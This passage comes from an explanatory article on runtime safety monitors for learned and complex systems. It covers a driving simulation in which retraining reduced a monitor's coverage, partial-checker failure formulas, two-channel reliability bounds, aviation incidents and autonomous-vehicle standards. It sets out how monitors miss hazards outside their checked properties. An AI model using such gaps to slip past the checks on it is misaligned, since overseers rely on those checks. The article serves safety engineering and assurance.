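1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded every command.
2. The simulator replayed the same trip with the monitor watching. Its brakes became active only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

The replay was necessary because a false alarm early in a trip could slow the car down and keep it from meeting the hazard that had caused the crash. Disabling the brakes until the end let the researchers find out whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

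#### A safer controller in a less safe car

Without the monitor, the first version of the controller crashed about once per kilometre. The fifth crashed 0.29 times per kilometre in default traffic, the best result of the five. Progress was uneven, however, and the second version was better than the third and fourth. The revealing comparison is between the second version and the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
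|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth controller was safer than the second at every level of traffic when driving alone, but it crashed more often than the second when the monitor was on. The difference was largest with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth controller had 26% fewer crashes alone but 18% more with the monitor.

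Training was still worthwhile, since the car was safer with the fifth controller than with the first. The monitor also prevented more than half of the crashes of every version. But developers who stopped testing the complete car after the second version would have underestimated how often it crashed with the fifth. They would have combined the fifth controller's crash rate with the monitor's coverage measured on the second, and predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. The measured average was 0.174.

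#### Where the extra accidents come from

A small example with invented numbers shows how an improvement to one part can make the whole worse. Suppose that a monitor always stops the car in time when a vehicle ahead slows down, but never when someone crosses from the side. Over a fixed distance, the controller gets into these hazards before and after further training:

| | Hazards before | Stopped | Accidents | Hazards after | Stopped | Accidents |
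|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 90 | 90 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Someone crosses from the side | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **10** | **30** | **18** | **12** |

Training has removed 70% of the hazards, so the controller by itself is much safer. The monitor handles each kind of hazard just as well as before, but its coverage has fallen from 90% to 60% because training removed mostly the hazards it could handle. As a result, accidents have risen from 10 to 12.

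The rise comes entirely from the two additional hazards in the second row. Perhaps the controller learned to keep its distance from other cars but also to take junctions a little faster. If the second row had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to 18 out of 28 (64%), but the car would have had the same number of accidents as before. A fall in coverage is therefore a sign of danger only when the doer also gets into more of the situations that the monitor cannot handle.

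For the same reason, the problem affects only monitors that miss some hazards, not a Simplex checker whose guarantee holds whatever the doer does.

### How far the driving result can be trusted

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They give no confidence intervals, but the standard errors can be estimated roughly. Each controller made 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip. If every trip ended in a crash, the fall in coverage from 75% to 60% with twice the vehicles would be more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 18% rise in the car's crash rate is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors. In default traffic, 0.120 and 0.125 are so close that rounding in the published figures could explain the difference. The difference goes the same way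 at all four traffic levels, which makes the rise more credible, though the levels share the same controllers and routes.

All five versions also came from a single training run, and another run might have produced a controller whose remaining mistakes were easier for the monitor to catch. In slides from the year before, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) report a smaller drop, from 82% of crashes prevented by the monitor at the second stage to 74% at the fifth. The size of the drop evidently depends on details of the experiment.

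Even the best controller crashed about every three and a half kilometres when it drove alone in default traffic. This gave the researchers plenty of crashes to count, but a mature system might behave differently. Its developers would probably have already dealt with the common hazards, and each update might change the mix of hazards only slightly. However, if few hazards remain, a handful of new ones could change the proportion a great deal.

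The monitor would also need improvement. With the fifth controller and twice the vehicles, it raised a false alarm in 0.8% of the simulation steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 12 or 13 seconds, though they may come in bursts. Passengers would not accept a car that braked so often, and a less sensitive setting would probably prevent fewer crashes. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the replay method could show crashes that the monitor prevented but not crashes that it caused by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely on its own, but that trigger risky braking by the monitor.

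Despite these limits, the experiment refutes the assumption it was meant to test. A developer who wants to reuse an old coverage figure for a new controller needs a reason to believe that the mix of hazards has stayed the same. One case in which the controller improved and the mix changed is enough to show that improvement does not guarantee this.

### Measuring the pair after every update

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three measures that suit this problem because they apply to a doer and its monitor together. "Safety gain" is how much safer the monitor makes the system, "residual hazard" is the danger that remains, and "availability cost" is how much the monitor's interventions reduce the system's normal work. In the invented example, if every accident counts equally, training reduces the safety gain from 90 prevented accidents to 18 and raises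 the residual hazard from 10 accidents to 12. A developer who measured only the controller's 70% improvement would miss both changes.

A change in the surroundings can have a similar effect even if nobody touches the software. Shape of Code reran some of the AI-written missile programs with radar points that tended to lie closer together. Three failed up to 3.9 times as often as before, and another failed less often. The programs had not changed, but the new inputs exposed their mistakes more or less often. A driverless car that moves from wide suburban roads to a crowded old town will also meet different hazards, and a coverage figure from the suburbs may not apply there.

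Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the whole system each time they change the learned part. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing the controller and monitor separately. The work also grows as the controller improves. Suppose that the true coverage is 90% and the developers want to measure it with a standard error of 3 percentage points. They need about 100 hazards:

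√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

Collecting 100 hazards takes 100 kilometres of driving if the controller gets into one per kilometre. If it gets into one every 100,000 kilometres, the test takes 10 million kilometres, and the next update may arrive before the test has finished.

Simulation makes such distances practical, and developers can also stage hazards instead of waiting for them. A staged test shows how well the monitor handles one kind of hazard, which corresponds to a single row of the table above. It does not measure how often the new controller will get into that hazard, and this frequency is what changed in the example. To measure it, the developers still have to let the new controller drive, in a simulator or on the road, and record the hazards it gets into.

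Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms as a training signal would reduce coverage further. The controller would learn to avoid whatever sets off an alarm but would get no such signal from hazards the monitor misses. They leave this question to later experiments, along with tests of more thoroughly trained controllers and of repeated training runs.

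## What the cases share and how much safety a partial checker can support

The checks on engine computers, data-centre processors, language models and aircraft failed in similar ways, although the machines have little in common. The table lists what each check compared and what it missed. The cruise-control and missing-pedestrian rows are the invented examples from earlier sections.

| Case | Who checks | Against what | What passed | What was wrong |
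|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-vehicle argument | Safety layer | Heartbeat and self-test | A crashed planner whose timer kept sending the heartbeat | The wheels followed an old command |
| 2005 Toyota Camry | Watchdog | A regular restart signal | A computer whose timer kept restarting the watchdog | The throttle task was dead |
| E-Gas with cruise control | Second level of software | A torque limit | A request for more power on a bend | The requirement behind the request |
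| Data-centre processors | Test programs | Known answers | Processors entering service | Results with other data or at other temperatures |
| Claude, August 2025 | Anthropic's evaluations | Benchmark answers | Faulty versions of the service | Some users' answers |
| Qantas flight 72, air data unit | Built-in tests | Hardware, memory and dummy signals | Air data marked as valid | An angle of attack of 50.6 degrees instead of about 2 |
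| Qantas flight 72, flight computer | Monitor channel | Its own calculation from the same specification | The command for the first dive | The specification |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Auto GCAS | A terrain map | Any path clear of the ground | Another aircraft may be on that path |
| Missing pedestrian | Stopping-distance checker | The planner's list of objects | A plan to keep driving | The list left out a pedestrian |
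| Tesla FSD | Visibility detector | The state of the camera view | Poor visibility, with a late warning or none | FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead |

A health check can pass a component whose output is wrong, as the Camry's watchdog, the processor tests and the air data unit's built-in tests all did. None of them compared the output in use with what it should have been. Improving a health check can still be worthwhile, because a better watchdog would have caught the dead throttle task.

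A partial checker examines the output but misses any harm that is not on its list. Auto GCAS checks only for collisions with the ground, so it could work flawlessly for decades while F-16s collided with one another, and more testing would not change that.

The A330's monitor channel and the stopping-distance checker each checked something that mattered. But the monitor channel shared a specification with its doer, and the stopping-distance checker shared a list of objects with its own, so each repeated the doer's mistake.

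### The failures that a checker cannot stop

A short formula shows how much a partial checker can achieve. Let L be the rate at which the doer fails hazardously, u the share of those failures that violate no checked property, and c the share of the others that the checker stops. Unchecked failures get through at a rate of L × u. The others occur at a rate of L × (1 − u), and a share 1 − c of them gets through too. The remaining rate is

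L × [u + (1 − u)(1 − c)]

If L is 0.0001 per hour, u is 5% and c is 99.9%, this comes to

0.0001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 0.0000051 per hour

or about one failure in 196,000 hours instead of one in 10,000. That is a large improvement, but nearly all of what remains is outside the checker's list. A perfect checker would lower the rate only to 0.000005.

| Design | Hazardous failures per million hours |
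|---|---|
| No checker | 100 |
| Checker stops 90% of the failures it covers | 14.5 |
| Checker stops 99% | 5.95 |
| Checker stops 99.9% | 5.10 |
| Perfect checker | 5.00 |
| Checker stops 99.9%, and u falls from 5% to 2.5% | 2.60 |

A checker with this list can reduce the rate by at most a factor of 1/u, which here is 20. Once it stops 99% of what it covers, its developers gain more by extending the list than by perfecting the checks already on it.

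The formula also works for a health check if u is the share of hazardous failures that leave the component looking healthy. If 60% of a planner's dangerous outputs come from code running normally on sound hardware, a flawless heartbeat and self-test would still miss 60 of the 100 failures.

L × u is a fact about the doer alone, so the developers need evidence about the doer to support it. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.000005 per hour takes about

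3 / 0.000005 = 600,000 hours

of representative operation without a single failure of that kind. One robot running day and night would need 68 years. A fleet of 100 would need about eight months, provided that nobody changed the software and that somebody was looking for failures the checker does not report.

Developers also cannot treat u as a constant, because retraining can change the mix of hazards, as it did in the simulated-driving experiment. If retraining halves L by removing only failures that the checker could have handled, u doubles to 10%, and the rate for the pair falls only from 5.10 to 5.05 per million hours.

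The hardest figure to estimate is u, because it includes hazards that nobody has thought of. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* accepts that developers may overlook some hazardous scenarios, so it calls for monitoring customers' cars after release. One measure is a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre, in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. This analysis covers problems that the car has detected. A failure that no check covers may trigger no manoeuvre, so the company would have to learn about it in another way, such as from crash reports.

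### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Measuring c becomes harder as the checker improves, because the checker's failures become too rare to count. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) offers a way to use the checker's simplicity instead. The work grew out of an early 1990s problem with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

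Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, and its target was to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The second is much simpler and does not depend on software.

If each of two systems fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to conclude that both fail together on one in a million. That would be true only if their failures were independent, which those of the missile programs were not. One reason is that some demands are harder than others. For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if they fail independently within the hard group, both fail together on

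0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all demands, which is 100 times as often as the simple multiplication predicts.

Littlewood and Rushby replace the second system's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, where a perfect system is one that never fails. Rushby compares the two measures in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*. A system with a reliability of 0.999 can be expected to fail once in 1,000 demands. With a 0.999 probability of perfection, only one in 1,000 similarly engineered systems can be expected ever to fail. Over 10,000 demands, the system with 0.999 reliability is almost certain to fail at least once, while the one with a 0.999 probability of perfection still has at least a 99.9% chance of never failing.

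Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, it handles every demand, so both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
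4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and does not change from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

If both figures are 0.001, both channels fail together on at most one demand in a million. This bound does not require the channels to fail independently, because step 2 covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

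#### Mistakes common to both channels

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be wrong for the same reason. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may be useless in the same situation. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes

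C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider 0.00001 a reasonable value for C, also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With 0.001 for each channel, the total is about 0.000011, and common mistakes account for ten elevenths of it. Making each channel ten times better would lower the total only to 0.00001001. C therefore limits a pair of channels much as L × u limits a partial checker.

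The estimate of pB is the weakest part of the method, because nobody can build 1,000 similar checkers and count the flawed ones. Littlewood and Rushby argue that an assessor can justify a figure of about 0.001 for a small program that engineers have formally verified, meaning they have proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Even with a proof, the specification may not express what the engineers meant, the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof, or the proof software may have a bug.

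The specification itself can be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby cite work in which researchers used software to analyse formal specifications that had never been analysed that way, and found flaws in most of them. Engineers can reduce the risk by testing whether the specification has the consequences they expect, but the final figure is still an expert's judgement. A single failure in the final tests would also invalidate that figure, because it would disprove perfection.

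### When the checker acts wrongly on its own

A reactor's protection system waits for a demand, whereas a robot's planner works all the time and its checker watches it. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby use rates:

missed failures per hour ≤ M + F × pB

F is the rate at which the doer violates the checked property, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. If F is 0.0001 per hour and pB is 0.001, the second term is one failure in ten million hours.

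The checker also introduces a danger of its own, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. The doer's reliability offers no protection against this, since the checker can do it while the doer is working perfectly. Leaving shared parts aside, the rate of wrongful interventions is at most the rate at which a flawed checker would make them, multiplied by the probability that the checker has such a flaw. If a flawed checker would intervene wrongly once in 1,000 hours, and the probability of the flaw is 0.001, the result is

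0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour

This is ten times the rate of missed failures in the same example. For a delivery robot, most wrongful stops are a nuisance, so the trade is worthwhile. For a car on a motorway, a wrongful stop could be as deadly as a missed obstacle, and these stops would then make up most of the remaining risk. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that either a wrongful intervention must do little harm or the checker must meet a far stricter standard, such as a one-in-a-million probability of being flawed in this way. Extensive testing of the checker can relax that requirement somewhat.

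#### Perfect for the property checked

On 12 May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, made an emergency worse while working as designed. The aircraft had stalled several times in a row and was rolling violently. The monitor's designers had considered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second implausible, so when the sensors correctly reported one, the monitor treated it as a sign of faulty data and reset a data connection. The pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to regain control.

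This monitor could have been perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because it did exactly what its designers had specified, but a high roll rate did not reliably indicate a fault. Littlewood and Rushby see no credible way to estimate the probability that a property is the right one to monitor. Instead, they treat the property as a component with its own failure rate, which adds to the monitor's. If a high roll rate wrongly triggered the monitor once in 10,000 hours, proving the monitor's code correct would not change that figure.

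The same reasoning applies to the heartbeat argument. A 20-line program could be a perfect monitor for missed heartbeats, but it is certainly an imperfect monitor for dangerous steering. For dangerous steering, pB is therefore 1, and multiplying the doer's failure probability by 1 does not reduce it.

### Monitors taken from the assurance case

Designers need a systematic way to choose the property a checker tests, because so much depends on it. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, expects little benefit from monitoring properties taken from the software's detailed requirements, because developers of critical software already test it thoroughly against them and it usually meets them. Serious trouble tends to arise when every piece of software meets its requirements but the system as a whole is still unsafe.

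His main example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, which ran short of fuel in its engine tanks although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled fuel transfer between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one sent commands to the pumps. Both had known faults that the rules permitted in flight, and the one judged healthier could no longer send anything over the data connection, so the correct commands it calculated never reached the pumps. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the displays used the backup's output only if both computers had failed, and neither reported a complete failure. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

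In this case, the health check caused harm twice, first by selecting the wrong computer and then by preventing the backup from being used. Checking the fuel computers against their detailed requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were flawed.

Rushby proposes taking the monitored properties from the assurance case. An assurance case for the fuel system would have to claim that the tanks feeding the engines never fall below a minimum level. A monitor for this claim only needs to compare the fuel levels with that minimum, and it would have raised an alarm whichever computer was in charge and whatever had gone wrong. If the monitor used the same fuel sensors as the computers, a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. M accounts for this kind of failure.

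Some claims need rewording before a monitor can check them. A monitor can detect that something bad has happened, but it can never establish that a good thing will not happen eventually. For example, "The pumps will move fuel when necessary" sets no deadline, so there is no moment at which it becomes false. A monitor can check the claim if it is reworded as "The pumps run at least once an hour", which becomes false when an hour passes without the pumps running.

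#### Finding the assumptions

A monitor can also watch some of the assumptions in an assurance case. Rushby suggests writing each step of the argument as a theorem that the design satisfies a claim if certain assumptions hold. Software can then search for situations where the claim fails even though every stated assumption holds. Each counterexample reveals a missing assumption or a flaw in the design.

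Rushby demonstrated this on a pair of identical controllers that receive the same sensor data and compare their outputs. It seems obvious that the comparison will expose a faulty controller. The search turned up three conditions that the argument needs:

- If both controllers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the controllers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same input, it is the correct one.

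Under these conditions, the software proved that the pair either reports a fault or gives the same output as an ideal controller. Qantas flight 72 violated the last condition, because both channels of the flight computer received the same false angle of attack. Even the full proof would not have exposed the flawed filter, because the ideal controller in Rushby's model follows the same control rules as the real ones, and a mistake in those rules would make all three wrong.

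A monitor cannot check every assumption. In August 2005, an air data unit on a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed at most one. To monitor that assumption, the aircraft would have needed a reliable way to count its faulty accelerometers, and with that it could easily have tolerated the faults. Monitors derived from an assurance case also miss whatever the case omits, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledged about their self-certifying robots.

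For machine-learned perception, designers may have to monitor a property that only indirectly supports the safety claim. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes a monitor that uses a car's location and a map to predict what the cameras should show, such as a petrol station on the left. If the vision software reports the petrol station, it is at least interpreting the current scene with some accuracy. This check would catch a frozen camera, which a heartbeat cannot, but it would not show that the software has detected a pedestrian in front of the petrol station. Rushby's general rule is that a monitor gives stronger assurance the closer its property is to the top-level safety claim.

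### An honest claim for the delivery robot

The delivery robot from the first section had a checker for distance and speed. Suppose its designers have added a device that cuts the power if the battery gets too hot. They list five hazards and the rate at which the planner would cause each one without a checker; the rates here are invented. Each checker stops 99.9% of the failures it covers.

| Hazard | Checker | Failures per million hours | Left after checking | Must the planner be assured? |
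|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a person or object on the pavement | Distance sensor that stops the wheels | 65 | 0.065 | Only for obstacles the sensor cannot detect |
| Exceeds its speed limit | Wheel-speed limiter | 20 | 0.020 | No |
| Overheats its battery | Temperature cut-off | 10 | 0.010 | No |
| Enters a road in front of traffic | None | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Stops where it endangers itself or others | None | 1 | 1 | Yes, and so must the checkers |
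| **Total** | | **100** | **5.095** | |

These figures come from the formula with u at 5%. Property coverage is only 60%, yet the three checked hazards account for 95% of the failures. Neither percentage measures severity. A van that swerves to avoid the robot may kill someone, while many collisions at walking pace would cause only bruises.

The checkers themselves can cause the hazard in the last row. If the distance sensor mistakes a blowing leaf for an obstacle while the robot is halfway across a road, the checker stops the robot in front of traffic. The figure of 1 leaves out these stops, so the true total is higher.

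A misleading claim would be that an independent safety monitor stops 99.9% of the planner's dangerous failures. This holds only for the failures it covers, and the share of all of them is 94.9%. An honest version might read:

"The distance checker stops the robot before it hits any obstacle that its sensor can detect, whatever the planner does, as long as the brakes achieve the deceleration we measured on wet paving. Separate devices limit speed and battery temperature. No checker covers road crossings or the choice of stopping place, so safety there depends on the planner, and we give our evidence for it below."

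The malicious-doer test is a quick way to review the last column, because a hostile planner would head straight for the rows marked "yes".

The designers could change those rows by restricting the robot to routes without road crossings and adding a checker that compares its position with a map of permitted pavements. If that checker also stopped 99.9% of the failures it covered, the total would fall from about 5.1 to 1.1 per million hours. But the robot would serve fewer customers, and its safety would depend on accurate positioning, which is often difficult between tall buildings. A remote operator could approve each crossing instead, but the safety case would then need evidence about the operator's attention and the radio link.

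### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

Two recent documents deal with safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves. Neither offers a level of monitoring that would be enough by itself.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles. UL describes it as a list of topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the vehicle's whole life cycle. It is meant for vehicles with no human operator to respond to a fault, so developers have to explain what will detect the fault and what will happen next. Because the standard sets no pass mark for safety, developers cannot satisfy it by quoting a diagnostic coverage of 99%, and have to argue that the coverage is enough for their particular vehicle.

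Each clause of the standard contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which are points for developers to consider, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. These prompts can help reduce u by reminding developers of hazards they had missed. But developers still have to recognise which prompts matter, and no list can contain every hazard.

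The wording of a claim also matters. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* gives the example of a safety case for avoiding pedestrians, with the actions "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". The word "detected" limits the first action to pedestrians that the perception software has found. A car could perform both actions correctly and still hit a pedestrian the software missed, so the safety case also needs a claim about detection, with its own evidence.

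ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, 2025) covers automated driving at levels 3 and 4, in which the system performs the whole driving task under specified conditions. A level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A safety case under ISO/TS 5083 applies to a given feature in a given environment, so a case for motorway driving does not cover city streets, where the value of u could be quite different.

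The definitions in ISO/TS 5083 still allow the mistake of treating a passed health check as proof that a component's calculations are correct. A failure is a deviation from intended behaviour that results from a fault. The fallback, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop or hands control to a person, follows either a failure that affects driving or the vehicle's departure from the conditions it was designed for. If a car overlooks a pedestrian in ordinary weather with every part working as designed, it is doubtful that it has had a failure or left those conditions. Developers who relied only on fault detection and the fallback would have no way to handle this case. The document does not recommend this, since it also covers safety by design, validation, and monitoring of vehicles in use. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it appeared in April 2025, and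 ISO has since marked it for revision.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says that standards alone are not enough to assure the safety of vehicles driven by a single AI system, because such vehicles lack validated standards. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which reviewers record "defeaters", or reasons an argument might be wrong. For the delivery robot, a reviewer could write "the planner drives into the road in front of a van" beside the claim that the monitor keeps the robot safe. The developers would then have to add a checker for road crossings, produce evidence about the planner, or withdraw the claim.
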